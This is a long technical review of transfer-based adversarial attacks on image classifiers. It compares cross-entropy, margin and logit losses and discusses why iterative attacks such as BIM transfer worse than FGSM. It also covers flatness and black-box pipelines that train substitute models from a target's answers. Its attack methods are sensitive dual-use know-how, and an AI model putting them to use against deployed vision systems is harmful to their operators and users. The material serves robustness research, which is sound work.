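The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is p_i for each wrong class i and p_y − 1 for the true class y, where p_i is the softmax probability of class i. The gradient of the margin loss, max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y, is −1 for the true class, 1 for the wrong class with the largest logit and 0 for every other class. The gradient of the plain logit loss, −z_y, is −1 for the true class and 0 for the rest.

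Take the logits (5, 2, 0), with the first class true. The probabilities are about 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006, and an untargeted attack raises the loss along these gradients:

| Loss | Gradient | Scaled so that the first entry is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (−0.054, 0.047, 0.006) | (−1, 0.88, 0.12) |
| Logit margin | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| Plain logit | (−1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |

The cross-entropy gradient is almost twenty times smaller than the margin gradient, but this doesn't affect a sign step, which discards the gradient's scale. The steps can still differ because cross-entropy divides its upward push between the two wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities, while the margin loss applies all of it to the second class.

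With two classes, there is only one competing logit to raise, so the cross-entropy and margin gradients point the same way. With respect to the true and competing logits, the cross-entropy gradient is (1 − p) · (−1, 1), where p is the probability of the true class, and the margin gradient is (−1, 1). BIM and PGD therefore take identical steps with either loss, and MI-FGSM does too because it divides each gradient by its L1 norm.

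With three classes, cross-entropy and the margin loss can move a pixel in opposite directions. Suppose that brightening a pixel does not change the first logit, raises the second at a rate of 1 and lowers the third at a rate of 10. The margin loss has a gradient of 1 at that pixel, so an attack using it brightens the pixel. Cross-entropy has a gradient of 0.047 − 0.064 = −0.017, so an attack using it darkens the pixel.

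### Temperature links the three losses

Dividing the logits by a temperature T before the softmax, as defensive distillation does, changes how evenly the cross-entropy gradient is spread over the logits other than the label's. For the same three logits, the scaled gradient is (−1, 0.98, 0.02) at T = 0.5, (−1, 0.88, 0.12) at T = 1 and (−1, 0.60, 0.40) at T = 5. It approaches (−1, 0.5, 0.5) as T grows.

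Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, identify the low-temperature limit as the margin loss. The high-temperature limit is their own relative cross-entropy loss, which is the cross-entropy for the true label minus the average cross-entropy over all K labels. The logarithms cancel, leaving the mean logit minus the true label's logit.

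Zhang and colleagues also noticed that a classifier's logits nearly always sum to about zero, on clean and adversarial images alike. If so, the mean logit hardly changes, and relative cross-entropy is almost the same as the plain logit loss. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) reached the same equivalence in *Logit Margin Matters* by noting that the weight vectors in a network's last layer roughly cancel when summed. This makes the gradient of high-temperature cross-entropy a scaled-down copy of the plain logit gradient, so the three losses are nearly the same loss at three temperatures.

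### Saturation

A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy for the chosen class t, and the derivative of this loss with respect to the target logit z_t is −(1 − p_t), where p_t is the softmax probability of class t. If z_t has reached 10 and the other two logits are 0, p_t is 0.99991 and the derivative is only about −0.00009. The plain logit loss for a targeted attack is −z_t, and its derivative is −1 at any value of the logit.

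The cross-entropy gradient grows during an untargeted attack, so saturation is mainly a problem for long targeted attacks, which take most of their steps after the surrogate has begun assigning the image to the target class.

Weng and colleagues tracked the logits of 50 adversarial examples on a ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the gap between the logits of the target class and competing classes widened in the first few steps and then stopped growing. All the logits then gradually fell together, which leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. Under the plain logit loss, the gap kept growing, although the competing classes' logits also rose.

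This vanishing gradient can't fully explain why cross-entropy transfers poorly, though it is the usual explanation. Multiplying a gradient by 0.00009 doesn't change its sign, and MI-FGSM's normalisation removes the factor. The gradient's size matters only if the code adds up raw gradients, because early steps then outweigh later ones. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2020) omits the normalisation from its printed algorithm, while *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) includes it.

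When the gradient is normalised, the loss can help only through the gradient's direction. If the target logit is 10 and its rivals are at 4 and 0, 98% of cross-entropy's downward push falls on the class at 4. At temperature T = 5, that share falls to 69%. Which class comes second may well be specific to the surrogate, so spreading the push over more rivals probably makes the result less dependent on the surrogate, though none of these papers tests this effect separately from that of the gradient's size.

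### Replacing cross-entropy in targeted attacks

Li and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a distance whose gradient grows as the attack nears its goal. They divide the logits by their L1 norm to get a vector u, and compare it with a vector v that has a 1 for the target class and 0 elsewhere:

d(u, v) = arccosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

The first term is a distance in the Poincaré ball, a geometry in which lengths grow without limit towards the edge. The vector v lies on the edge, infinitely far from every other point, so the attack first subtracts 0.0001 from its entries and sets any negative ones to zero. The second term, a triplet loss, pushes the logits away from the original class.

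Li and colleagues object to cross-entropy because, late in the attack, momentum makes successive steps nearly identical. Dong and colleagues had considered this steadiness an advantage of MI-FGSM. Li and colleagues agree for untargeted attacks, which only have to move away from a class, but argue that a targeted attack has to keep adjusting as it approaches its target class.

Targeted attacks were run on five ImageNet models at once for 20 steps, with a perturbation budget of 16, and tested on a sixth model. The average transfer rate was 29.1% with cross-entropy, 35.9% with the Poincaré distance, and 38.0% with the Poincaré distance plus the triplet loss.

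Zhao and colleagues found that much of this advantage was speed. In a similar test with a held-out sixth model, the combined Poincaré loss scored 56.8% after 20 steps and 84.4% after 100, compared with 51.6% and 87.7% for cross-entropy and 57.8% and 88.1% for the plain logit loss. The surrogates included close relatives of each target, which makes transfer easy, and all three losses ended with similar scores.

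They differ far more with a single surrogate. The next table gives targeted transfer rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121:

| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Poincaré and triplet | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Plain logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

At 20 steps, a common attack length at the time, the losses perform similarly. Zhang and colleagues got a similar spread between the same two architectures after 200 steps: 38.2% for cross-entropy, 55.3% for the Poincaré loss and 70.2% for relative cross-entropy. Since relative cross-entropy is nearly the same as the plain logit loss, this amounts to an independent replication.

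Targeted transfer depends on more than the loss. In both studies, the attacks also used momentum, random resizing and padding of the image at each step, and smoothing of the gradient. Zhao and colleagues report that momentum alone left targeted transfer about as poor as before, and that random resizing made the biggest difference. Transfer also depends on the surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, the plain logit loss raised the success rate from 0.6% to only 11.2%. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the rate did not exceed 5.3% on any target model.

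The difficulty of the target class also affects the comparison. When the target was the class ranked second for the clean image, Zhao and colleagues found that cross-entropy did better than the plain logit loss (89.9% against 83.8%). When the target was the lowest-ranked class, cross-entropy did much worse (25.1% against 52.8%). Weng and colleagues repeated the test and got almost the same figures for the logit loss (83.7% and 52.4%) but much lower ones for cross-entropy (77.4% and 7.0%). The logit loss therefore led on both targets in their test, so cross-entropy's lead on easy targets may not be reproducible.

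### Should the attack push rivals down?

Zhao and colleagues also tried the Carlini-Wagner margin loss in the same targeted attack, and it transferred worse than the plain logit loss at every confidence setting they tested. They suggest that lowering the other classes' logits interferes with raising the target logit. Weng and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that the attack has to keep widening the gap between the target logit and the others.

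The two positions are easier to reconcile once temperature comes in, because the margin loss pushes down only one rival at a time. Weng and colleagues varied the temperature of cross-entropy and ran each attack for 300 steps:

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 42.7% | 0.6% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 67.7% | 1.8% |
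| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8% | 6.9% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0% | 9.7% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 74.3% | 11.1% |
| Plain logit | 71.8% | 11.6% |

Cross-entropy transfers worst at low temperatures, where it resembles the margin loss. With ResNet-50 as the source model, a moderate temperature beats the logit loss by six points, so lowering the highest competing logits seems to help as long as the loss doesn't concentrate on one or two of them. With VGG-16 as the source, there is no such benefit.

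The best temperature T, like the Carlini-Wagner confidence κ, depends on the scale of the surrogate's logits. Weng and colleagues avoid choosing T by dividing the logits at each step by the current gap between the top two. This fixes the gap at 1, so the target's probability can never exceed 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. This version reached 76.5% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 12.0% with VGG-16.

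They also tried maximising the cosine between the surrogate's final features and the target class's weight vector, which ignores the size of the logits. This reached 77.2% from ResNet-50 but 0.5% from VGG-16, and they do not explain the failure. Combining it with T = 5 gave 82.4%, their best result from ResNet-50.

An unbounded loss can outweigh a second objective added to it. The Self-Universality attack also rewards cosine similarity between the features of the whole image and those of a crop. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) found that adding this term to the plain logit loss helped little, because the logit can grow indefinitely while cosine similarity can't exceed 1.

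### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran five targeted methods from a ResNet-50 surrogate, with 300 steps and a budget of 16/255. Their published averages cover 13 models and defences, including the surrogate. The last column below excludes the surrogate.

| Method | Success on the surrogate | Published average | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré and triplet | 100.0% | 11.6% | 4.3% |
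| Plain logit | 57.2% | 14.8% | 11.2% |
| Logit margin | 56.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | 97.3% | 13.3% | 6.3% |
| Clean feature mixup | 99.1% | 37.7% | 32.4% |

"Logit margin" here means the calibration methods of Weng and colleagues, not the Carlini-Wagner margin loss. In this test, calibration does no better than the plain logit loss. Leaving out the surrogate widens the gap between the Poincaré loss and the plain logit loss from about three points to seven.

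Attacks using the plain logit loss fooled their own surrogate on only 57.2% of images, which is oddly low. This is possibly because the loss doesn't compare the target logit with those of other classes, so another class's logit can also rise and stay higher. But Zhang and colleagues fooled their ResNet-50 surrogate on about 99% of images with a nearly equivalent loss, so the low rate may come from the settings or the code.

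The transfer rates also differ from the earlier ones. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, the plain logit loss reached 22.8% in the benchmark and 62.7% in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues. From ResNet-50 to Inception v3, it reached 19.4% in the benchmark and 9.4% in their experiments. The benchmark used smaller images, and its default back-end attack for new objectives is MI-FGSM without random resizing. Rankings within one study are more trustworthy than comparisons of rates across studies.

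Clean feature mixup leads by a wide margin. *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes how it randomly mixes stored features of clean images into the surrogate's forward pass. The perturbation has to produce the target class despite this interference, which should favour perturbations that rely on a wider range of features. The method isn't a new loss on the logits, so an attacker can combine it with any of the losses above.

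In Wang and colleagues' results, feature-space fine-tuning, which strengthens features of the target class in a middle layer, scored below the plain logit loss. The results therefore don't support their conclusion that methods working on intermediate features consistently beat those working on the final logits. They also count the Poincaré loss as a feature method, although it is computed from logits.

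### Untargeted attacks

The clearest untargeted comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues, who varied the loss while keeping the attack fixed. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 20 steps of 4/255 and a budget of 16/255. They recorded the transfer rate and the true class's rank among the target model's 1,000 classes after the attack. The figures below are averages over five target models, and "BIM with additions" means BIM with momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing.

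| Loss | BIM: transfer rate | BIM: rank of true class | BIM with additions: transfer rate | BIM with additions: rank of true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 69.2% | 17 | 93.2% | 72 |
| Cross-entropy | 69.8% | 37 | 95.5% | 194 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 71.3% | 76 | 95.6% | 388 |

The transfer rates are within about two points of each other, but the ranks differ by a factor of four or five. The margin loss pushes the image towards the nearest wrong class and leaves the true class high in the ranking. Relative cross-entropy pushes the true class down without favouring any particular wrong class.

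The choice of loss hardly matters to an attacker who only needs the top prediction to be wrong. It matters more if the target returns a list of likely labels and the attacker wants to keep the true label off that list. On the surrogate, the true class's lower rank also partly persisted when the image was changed. After random noise was added, the true class had an average rank of 33 with the margin loss, 71 with cross-entropy and 201 with relative cross-entropy.

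Some untargeted attacks use the plain logit loss anyway. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025) attacks classifiers of aerial and satellite images by lowering the true class's logit, to avoid the softmax's vanishing gradient, and adds a penalty that keeps the perturbation smooth. Vanishing gradients are a weaker reason to use the logit loss in untargeted attacks than in targeted ones.

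Wang and colleagues' untargeted benchmark results also suggest that adjusting the logits helps little. A method that rescales the logits with a temperature and adjusts the wrong classes' confidences averaged 36.5%, slightly below ordinary MI-FGSM at 38.3%. Losses computed from intermediate features ranged from 22.7% to 71.6%. The best, BFA, suppresses features that matter mainly to the surrogate and strengthens those that other models are likely to share, but it averaged 4.3% in the targeted test.

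## Why a stronger white-box attack often transfers worse

The number of gradient steps can affect an untargeted transfer attack more than the choice of loss does, and extra steps often lower its success rate on the target. BIM has a much higher success rate than FGSM on the surrogate but a lower one on the target.

### The 2016 experiment

Kurakin and colleagues reported this reversal in the ImageNet study where they found label leaking. They trained four networks from scratch: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and an Inception v4. For every ordered pair, they attacked 1,000 random images on one network with a budget of 16 and had the other network classify the results. Their transfer rate counts only images that the surrogate classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The next table shows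 their figures averaged over the four surrogates and the 12 pairs.

| Attack | Surrogate's error | Transfer rate (filtered) | Target's error on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 54% | 51% |
| BIM | 76% | 39% | 46% |
| Iterative, least likely class | over 99% | 12% | 31% |

The attacks rank in exactly the reverse order on the target as on the surrogate. But the filter accounts for much of the gap between FGSM and BIM, because FGSM fails on its surrogate more often. Over all 1,000 images, FGSM leads by about five points on average, and by only one or two between the two copies of Inception v3. These networks misclassify about 22% of clean images, so most of the 31% in the last row is probably ordinary error. FGSM's lead is clearer when an attack has to push the true class out of the target's top five, where FGSM succeeds on 26% of all images and BIM on 17%.

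The 2016 evidence was therefore weaker than the filtered rates suggest, but later results support the same conclusion. In the 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues, which does not filter, BIM fools the ResNet-50 surrogate twice as often as FGSM does. Against the other 12 models and defences, BIM succeeds 22% of the time on average, and FGSM 29%.

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice for black-box attackers, and that poor transfer gave models some indirect protection against multi-step ones. That protection is unreliable, since *Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* (2020) found that multi-step examples transfer rather easily when the attacker computes them on several models at once. Kurakin and colleagues also suggested that the better an attack fools its surrogate, the worse it might transfer. This doesn't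 hold in general, since MI-FGSM fools its surrogate as reliably as BIM and transfers about twice as well.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

Iterative attacks may transfer worse because they overfit to the parameters of one network, an explanation the 2016 study offered but did not test. If so, removing some of the surrogate's peculiarities should improve transfer even with the same attack.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried a similar approach in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Better Transferability via Masking Unimportant Parameters*. Before each gradient computation, they used |θᵢ · ∂J/∂θᵢ| to estimate how much the loss would change if the weight θᵢ were zero. They set the lowest-scoring 15% to 30% of the weights to zero for that step. Research on network pruning had shown that networks often predict nearly as well without many of their weights, so these weights were a plausible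 source of detail that other networks do not share.

Adding the masking to a strong existing attack raised average success rates by 4.9% with Inception v3 as the surrogate, 4.2% with Inception v4 and 2.9% with DenseNet-121. These gains are modest, and they may have a second cause, because the mask changes at every step and the attack therefore averages over many slightly different networks. That averaging could help even if the masked weights were harmless.

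Overfitting is a useful description, but it doesn't identify which features of the surrogate's loss mislead the attack. The other explanations try to.

### Perturbation size and gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the target's loss. Let h be the gradient of that loss at the clean image, and δ the perturbation that the attacker computed on the surrogate. For a small δ,

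target's loss at x + δ ≈ target's loss at x + h·δ

The inner product h·δ is the amount by which the attack raises the target's loss, and it has three factors:

h·δ = ‖δ‖₂ · ‖h‖₂ · cos(angle between δ and h)

The attacker can't change the length of the target's gradient h, but can make the perturbation δ longer, up to the budget, or point it closer to h. For a single L2 step along the surrogate's gradient g, the cosine between δ and h equals the cosine between g and h, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment. If the surrogate and target are the same model, this cosine is 1 and the attack is an ordinary white-box attack.

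Under an L-infinity budget of ε, FGSM raises the target's loss by about ε times the sum of sign(gᵢ)·hᵢ, where g is the surrogate's gradient and h is the target's. The increase is largest when the two gradients agree in sign at every pixel, as they do in the linear toy example.

Demontis and colleagues measure alignment at the clean image, where FGSM and BIM use the same gradient, so comparing the two attacks requires comparing their final perturbations. The toy surrogate with a kink at x₂ = 0.2 shows how BIM's perturbation can be shorter than FGSM's and also have a lower cosine with the direction that lowers the target's margin fastest.

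| Attack | L2 length of change | Cosine | Fall in target's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.52 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| BIM | 0.44 | 0.86 | 1.14 |

The target's margin starts at 1.3, so only FGSM fools it. BIM stops at the kink, so its change is shorter and points further from the best direction for attacking the target. If BIM's change were as long as FGSM's, it would lower the margin by 1.34, just enough to succeed, but it would exceed the L-infinity budget.

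Kurakin and colleagues also raised the perturbation budget from 8 to 16. The number of examples that fooled the surrogate grew by less than 1% for every attack, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%. At 8, the surrogate already misclassified nearly every image it would misclassify at 16, so almost all the benefit of the larger budget was better transfer.

Even without overfitting to the source model, minimum-norm attacks such as Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0 tend to transfer worse because their perturbations are only just large enough to fool that model. Demontis and colleagues instead used attacks that maximise confidence within a perturbation budget, because these tend to transfer better.

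The argument is first-order, so it holds only for small perturbations, or for larger ones if the target's loss has little curvature. A budget of 16 on an ImageNet network is far too large for the formula's numbers to be reliable, so the formula is better for identifying which factors matter than for predicting a transfer rate.

### Simple surrogates and undertrained ones

Demontis and colleagues tested the account on MNIST images of 8s and 9s. They trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 digits, using linear and nonlinear support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests. They trained a simple and a complex version of each type of model, usually by changing the strength of regularisation, which penalises complicated functions.

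Pairs of models with better-aligned gradients produced more similar perturbations. Alignment also correlated with the target's error under transfer relative to its error under a direct attack. Attacks built on simple surrogates transferred better on average than those built on complex ones, even with a fifth of the training data. Tests on Android malware gave the same main findings.

A complex model's loss changes more than a simple model's after retraining on a different sample of the same data. The target is in effect another retrained version of the surrogate, so a local maximum that an attack finds on the surrogate may not exist on the target.

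These were mostly small two-class models. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) found a similar effect in deep networks by stopping the surrogate's training early. They trained five architectures on CIFAR-10, saved each network after every pass through the data, and attacked the saved copies with a perturbation budget of 0.05 on a 0–1 scale. BIM and MI-FGSM both took 20 steps of 0.005. The table gives the accuracy of fully trained targets on examples made with a ResNet-18 surrogate, so lower figures mean better transfer.

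| Target | BIM, fully trained surrogate | MI-FGSM, fully trained surrogate | BIM, undertrained surrogate | MI-FGSM, undertrained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 22.4% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 35.4% | 26.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 21.6% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

MI-FGSM transfers clearly better than BIM from the fully trained surrogate, but BIM does just as well from the undertrained one, even though its settings are unchanged. This is probably the best evidence that BIM's weakness depends on the surrogate. Miller and Vosoughi attribute BIM's improvement to the undertrained surrogate's less curved loss and to its gradients, which more closely resemble those of other networks.

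Training took about 90 epochs, and in a detailed test with two ResNet-18 networks the best surrogates came from between epochs 20 and 40. They transferred well to the other network at almost every stage of its training, so matching the surrogate's stage to the target's was not the best strategy. Miller and Vosoughi chose the best stage after seeing the transfer results, which slightly inflates the results. But for all but one of the attacks, the same stage was best against every target, so an attacker could find it by testing on other models.

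The effect was less consistent on ImageNet. Undertraining a DenseNet-121 surrogate reduced ResNet-18's accuracy under MI-FGSM from 17.1% to 5.3%, but undertraining a MobileNetV2 surrogate made transfer slightly worse on three of five targets.

A smoother surrogate doesn't help against every target either. Adversarial training tends to make a network's loss smoother, but Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, found that adversarially trained surrogates did worse than ordinary ones against an undefended ResNet-50, by 35 percentage points on average. Against adversarially trained targets, the robust surrogates did better by about six points. One attack's success rate on a heavily defended vision transformer rose from 0.5% to 8.2% with a robust surrogate. Alignment would explain both results if robust networks' gradients resemble each other more than they resemble those of ordinary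 networks.

### Interactions between perturbed pixels

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) examines how the pixels in a perturbation work together. For example, if a perturbation draws a faint edge across an image, half of the edge may do nothing by itself, so each pixel's contribution depends on the others being there.

To measure this, they define v(S) as the strongest wrong logit minus the true logit when only the pixels in a set S are perturbed. A pixel's importance is its Shapley value, which in game theory divides a joint result among the players by averaging what each one adds to every possible group. The interaction between two pixels is the change in one pixel's importance when the other is perturbed too. It is positive if they reinforce each other and negative if they weaken each other. It is always zero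 in a linear model with two classes.

One hypothesis is that pixel changes that strongly reinforce each other form a pattern fitted to one network, which another network may not respond to. A multi-step attack provably produces larger such interactions, on average, than a single step of the same total size.

Interactions depend on curvature: to second order, the interaction between pixels i and j is δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of v. A follow-up, *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022), shows that multi-step attacks give more weight to the gradient components along the Hessian's top eigenvectors, the directions of greatest upward curvature.

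With many small gradient steps, directions in which the surrogate's loss curves upward dominate the final perturbation, and the target's loss may not curve the same way. Suppose the loss has curvature λ in some direction and the step sizes add up to β. One big step moves the input by β times the gradient's component in that direction. Many tiny steps move it by (e^(λβ) − 1)/λ times that component, because the gradient changes as the input moves. If λβ = 2, the many-step attack goes 3.2 times as far as the single step, and if λβ = −2, it goes only 0.43 times as far. Both this calculation and the proof about interactions use plain gradient steps, so they apply only loosely to FGSM and BIM, which use only the gradient's sign.

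Wang, Ren and colleagues generated perturbations on ResNets and DenseNets under many settings, all with the same L2 norm, and found that those with larger interactions tended to transfer worse. Perturbation size can't explain this result because the norm was fixed, a control that few studies in this area use.

They then subtracted the average interaction from the attack's objective. Calculating it exactly at the level of pixels takes too much computation, so they divided each image into a 16 by 16 grid. With 100 steps and a budget of 16/255, the penalty raised PGD's transfer rate from 37.6% to 63.0% between DenseNet-201 and Inception v4, and from 59.6% to 85.1% between ResNet-34 and ResNet-152.

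In the 2026 benchmark, the interaction penalty does only about as well as plain MI-FGSM. The benchmark usually uses 10 steps rather than 100, and Wang, Ren and colleagues had argued that momentum already reduces interactions, so there may have been little left to remove. Still, if the explanation is that general, penalising interactions should improve transfer under different settings too.

### Flatness and the doubts about it

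The flatness explanation is that an adversarial example transfers better when the surrogate's loss is also high at nearby points. If the target's loss surface is roughly the surrogate's shifted slightly, an example on a narrow peak may have a much lower loss on the target, while one on a broad plateau will still have a high loss. Ge and colleagues, whose PGN attack searches for such plateaus, acknowledged that they had experimental support for this idea but no theoretical analysis.

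The most direct measurements come from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), which compared nine attacks. It sampled 100 points around each adversarial example and computed the slope and standard deviation of the surrogate's loss. Flatness correlated very strongly with better transfer, and the standard deviation predicted transfer better than the slope did. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) also reports that its attack reaches flatter peaks and transfers better than rival attacks. It illustrates this with loss maps for four images, which are too few to test the idea.

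A correlation between flatness and transferability across attacks could have other causes. The flatter examples may have been more heavily perturbed, as the better-transferring ones were in Tao and colleagues' comparison.

The ranking of attacks also depends on the target, which the flatness of the surrogate's loss can't explain. RAP, an attack in the 2026 benchmark, seeks flat regions by adding the nearby perturbation that most weakens the attack before it computes each gradient. It beats VMI-FGSM on VGG-16, by 87.8% to 70.8%, but loses to it on a vision transformer, by 23.8% to 31.9%. Both attacks used the same surrogate, so the flatness of each attack's examples didn't change with the target.

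Theory has not settled the matter in flatness's favour. Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, derived a bound on transfer and used it to challenge the belief that flatter examples transfer better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, derived another, which supports flatness with a condition. They treat the surrogates as a sample from one distribution of models and the target as a draw from another. Roughly, their result is

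attack's expected failure on targets ≤ failure on surrogates + sharpness + difference between the two distributions

Flatness reduces only the sharpness term. If the surrogate is a ResNet-50 and the target is a vision transformer, the last term may be so large that the bound guarantees nothing, however flat the loss is. An upper bound also can't show that a sharp example will fail to transfer. Zheng and colleagues advise seeking flatness over a varied set of surrogates, which addresses both terms.

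Other work from 2025 qualifies the flatness account. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation* points out that the loss has to be high as well as flat. A clean image that the surrogate classifies with near certainty already sits in a very flat region, but it isn't adversarial. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* argues that very sharp regions within the perturbation budget can mislead attacks that estimate flatness from single nearby points. Its attack instead uses changes in the overall direction of the perturbation.

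In the February 2026 version of their paper, Djilani and colleagues still describe the results on flatness as conflicting, which seems fair. Searching for flat regions is a productive way to design attacks, but the evidence that flatness itself causes transfer is much weaker.

### When more steps help

BIM's transfer rate fell as Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from 1 to 10, but other attacks behave differently. Djilani and colleagues doubled and then quintupled the steps of nine transfer attacks. They used an ordinary WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate and two ResNet-50s as targets, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. TI-FGSM, in the table below, searches for perturbations that still work when the image shifts by a few pixels.

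| Attack and target | Usual steps | Twice as many | Five times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, ordinary | 88.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| TI-FGSM, ordinary | 83.5% | 89.3% | 93.5% |
| MI-FGSM, adversarially trained | 10.5% | 11.6% | 12.7% |
| TI-FGSM, adversarially trained | 15.6% | 17.6% | 18.7% |

Djilani and colleagues call the effect negligible, which is reasonable for the defended network but not for the ordinary one, where the gain was ten points. These results don't contradict the earlier decline, because plain BIM was not among the nine attacks tested. They show that extra steps needn't reduce transfer if the attack steadies its gradients.

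Rankings can therefore depend on how many steps an experiment runs. A comparison at 10 steps, for example, partly measures which attack peaks early. Wang, Ren and colleagues dealt with this by running every attack for 100 steps and scoring it at its best step, which they chose by leave-one-out validation.

BIM can also transfer better than FGSM when the surrogate closely resembles the target. If the two are the same model, BIM keeps its full white-box advantage. Dong and colleagues found that BIM beat FGSM between some members of the Inception family. A shared architecture does not guarantee this, since FGSM still transferred slightly better between Kurakin and colleagues' two copies of Inception v3. BIM can also transfer better from substitutes, which are models an attacker trains to imitate the target's answers.

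## How black-box pipelines use these attacks on a substitute model

A transfer attacker can leave BIM or PGD exactly as its designers wrote it and change what surrounds it: the surrogate, the image that goes in, or the gradient that comes out. The whole pipeline fits in a short loop:

```
obtain one or more surrogates
x_adv = x, or a random point near x                    # back-end
repeat T times:                                        # back-end
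    x_in  = x_adv, possibly resized at random
    z     = logits of the surrogate (or of several) for x_in
    L     = loss computed from z
    g     = gradient of L at x_adv, possibly with altered derivatives
    g     = g, possibly smoothed
    x_adv = x_adv moved according to g                 # back-end
    x_adv = x_adv clipped to the budget                # back-end
send x_adv to the target
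```

The back-end attack supplies the marked lines. FGSM sets T to 1, PGD randomises the start, and MI-FGSM keeps a running sum of the gradients. The loss usually comes with the back-end, but an attacker can swap it. An attacker can also change the remaining lines without editing the back-end attack's code.

Carlini-Wagner fits this loop less neatly. Its loss includes the distance from the original image, it has no projection, and it repeats the whole loop to search over values of the penalty weight c. That search depends on checking whether each round succeeded, and the check becomes noisy if the image changes at random before every forward pass.

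Black-box pipelines reuse white-box attacks mainly because these attacks need only a gradient, which any differentiable surrogate provides. They also make no queries to the target. In *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) describe the attacker running "any number of white-box attacks" once a substitute exists. Additions to the attack loop often work with many attacks too. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes Curls & Whey, which works with FGSM, BIM, MI-FGSM or Carlini-Wagner.

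These attacks are also convenient because standard libraries contain all five. A researcher with a new surrogate or transformation can compare it with earlier work by keeping the attack fixed. But people may carry over settings meant for white-box tests. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) used the CleverHans library and ran Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0, a reasonable setting for a white-box test but the attack's weakest for transfer.

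### Downloaded and copied models

The easiest surrogate to obtain is a public pretrained model. The attacker can get one without querying the target, but only if someone has published a model for a similar task.

An attacker might build a substitute by copying the target's weights. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) studies how to recover them from a device's power consumption. It ran PGD for 75 steps with ε = 5/255 and found, as others had, that attacks using an ordinary surrogate trained on CIFAR-10 did worse than white-box attacks. The extracted models were equivalent to the target for making adversarial examples, though they were not exact replicas. Not every extraction succeeded, and few attackers can measure the power consumption of a remote server, so most work on substitutes uses the target's answers to queries.

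### Training a substitute on the target's labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who sees only the target's predicted labels and has no large dataset. The attacker collects a few images, asks the target to label them, and trains a substitute on the results. Each image x in the set then produces a new one:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x))

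Here F_y is the probability the substitute assigns to y, the label the target gave. The attacker sends the new images to the target for labelling, retrains the substitute, and repeats.

The plus sign in this formula moves the image towards a higher score for its own class. With a minus sign, the formula would be an FGSM step of size λ on the substitute, because lowering a label's probability raises its cross-entropy. A refinement switches the sign every few rounds, which in one test raised the substitute's agreement with the target from 78.0% to 89.3%.

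The training set doubles each round, so 100 starting images lead to 6,400 queries after six rounds. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues extended only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third. Ten rounds then took 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

Papernot et al. (2017) first attacked a digit classifier that MetaMind had trained automatically on MNIST images and hosted online. They made one substitute from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The substitutes classified only 81.2% and 67.0% of test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the target. FGSM examples made on them at ε = 0.3 still fooled the target 84.2% and 78.7% of the time. About five points of each figure could be ordinary error, since the test used all 10,000 test images, including those the target already misclassified. With logistic regression substitutes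 and 800 queries, the rates were 96% on a model hosted by Amazon and 89% on one hosted by Google.

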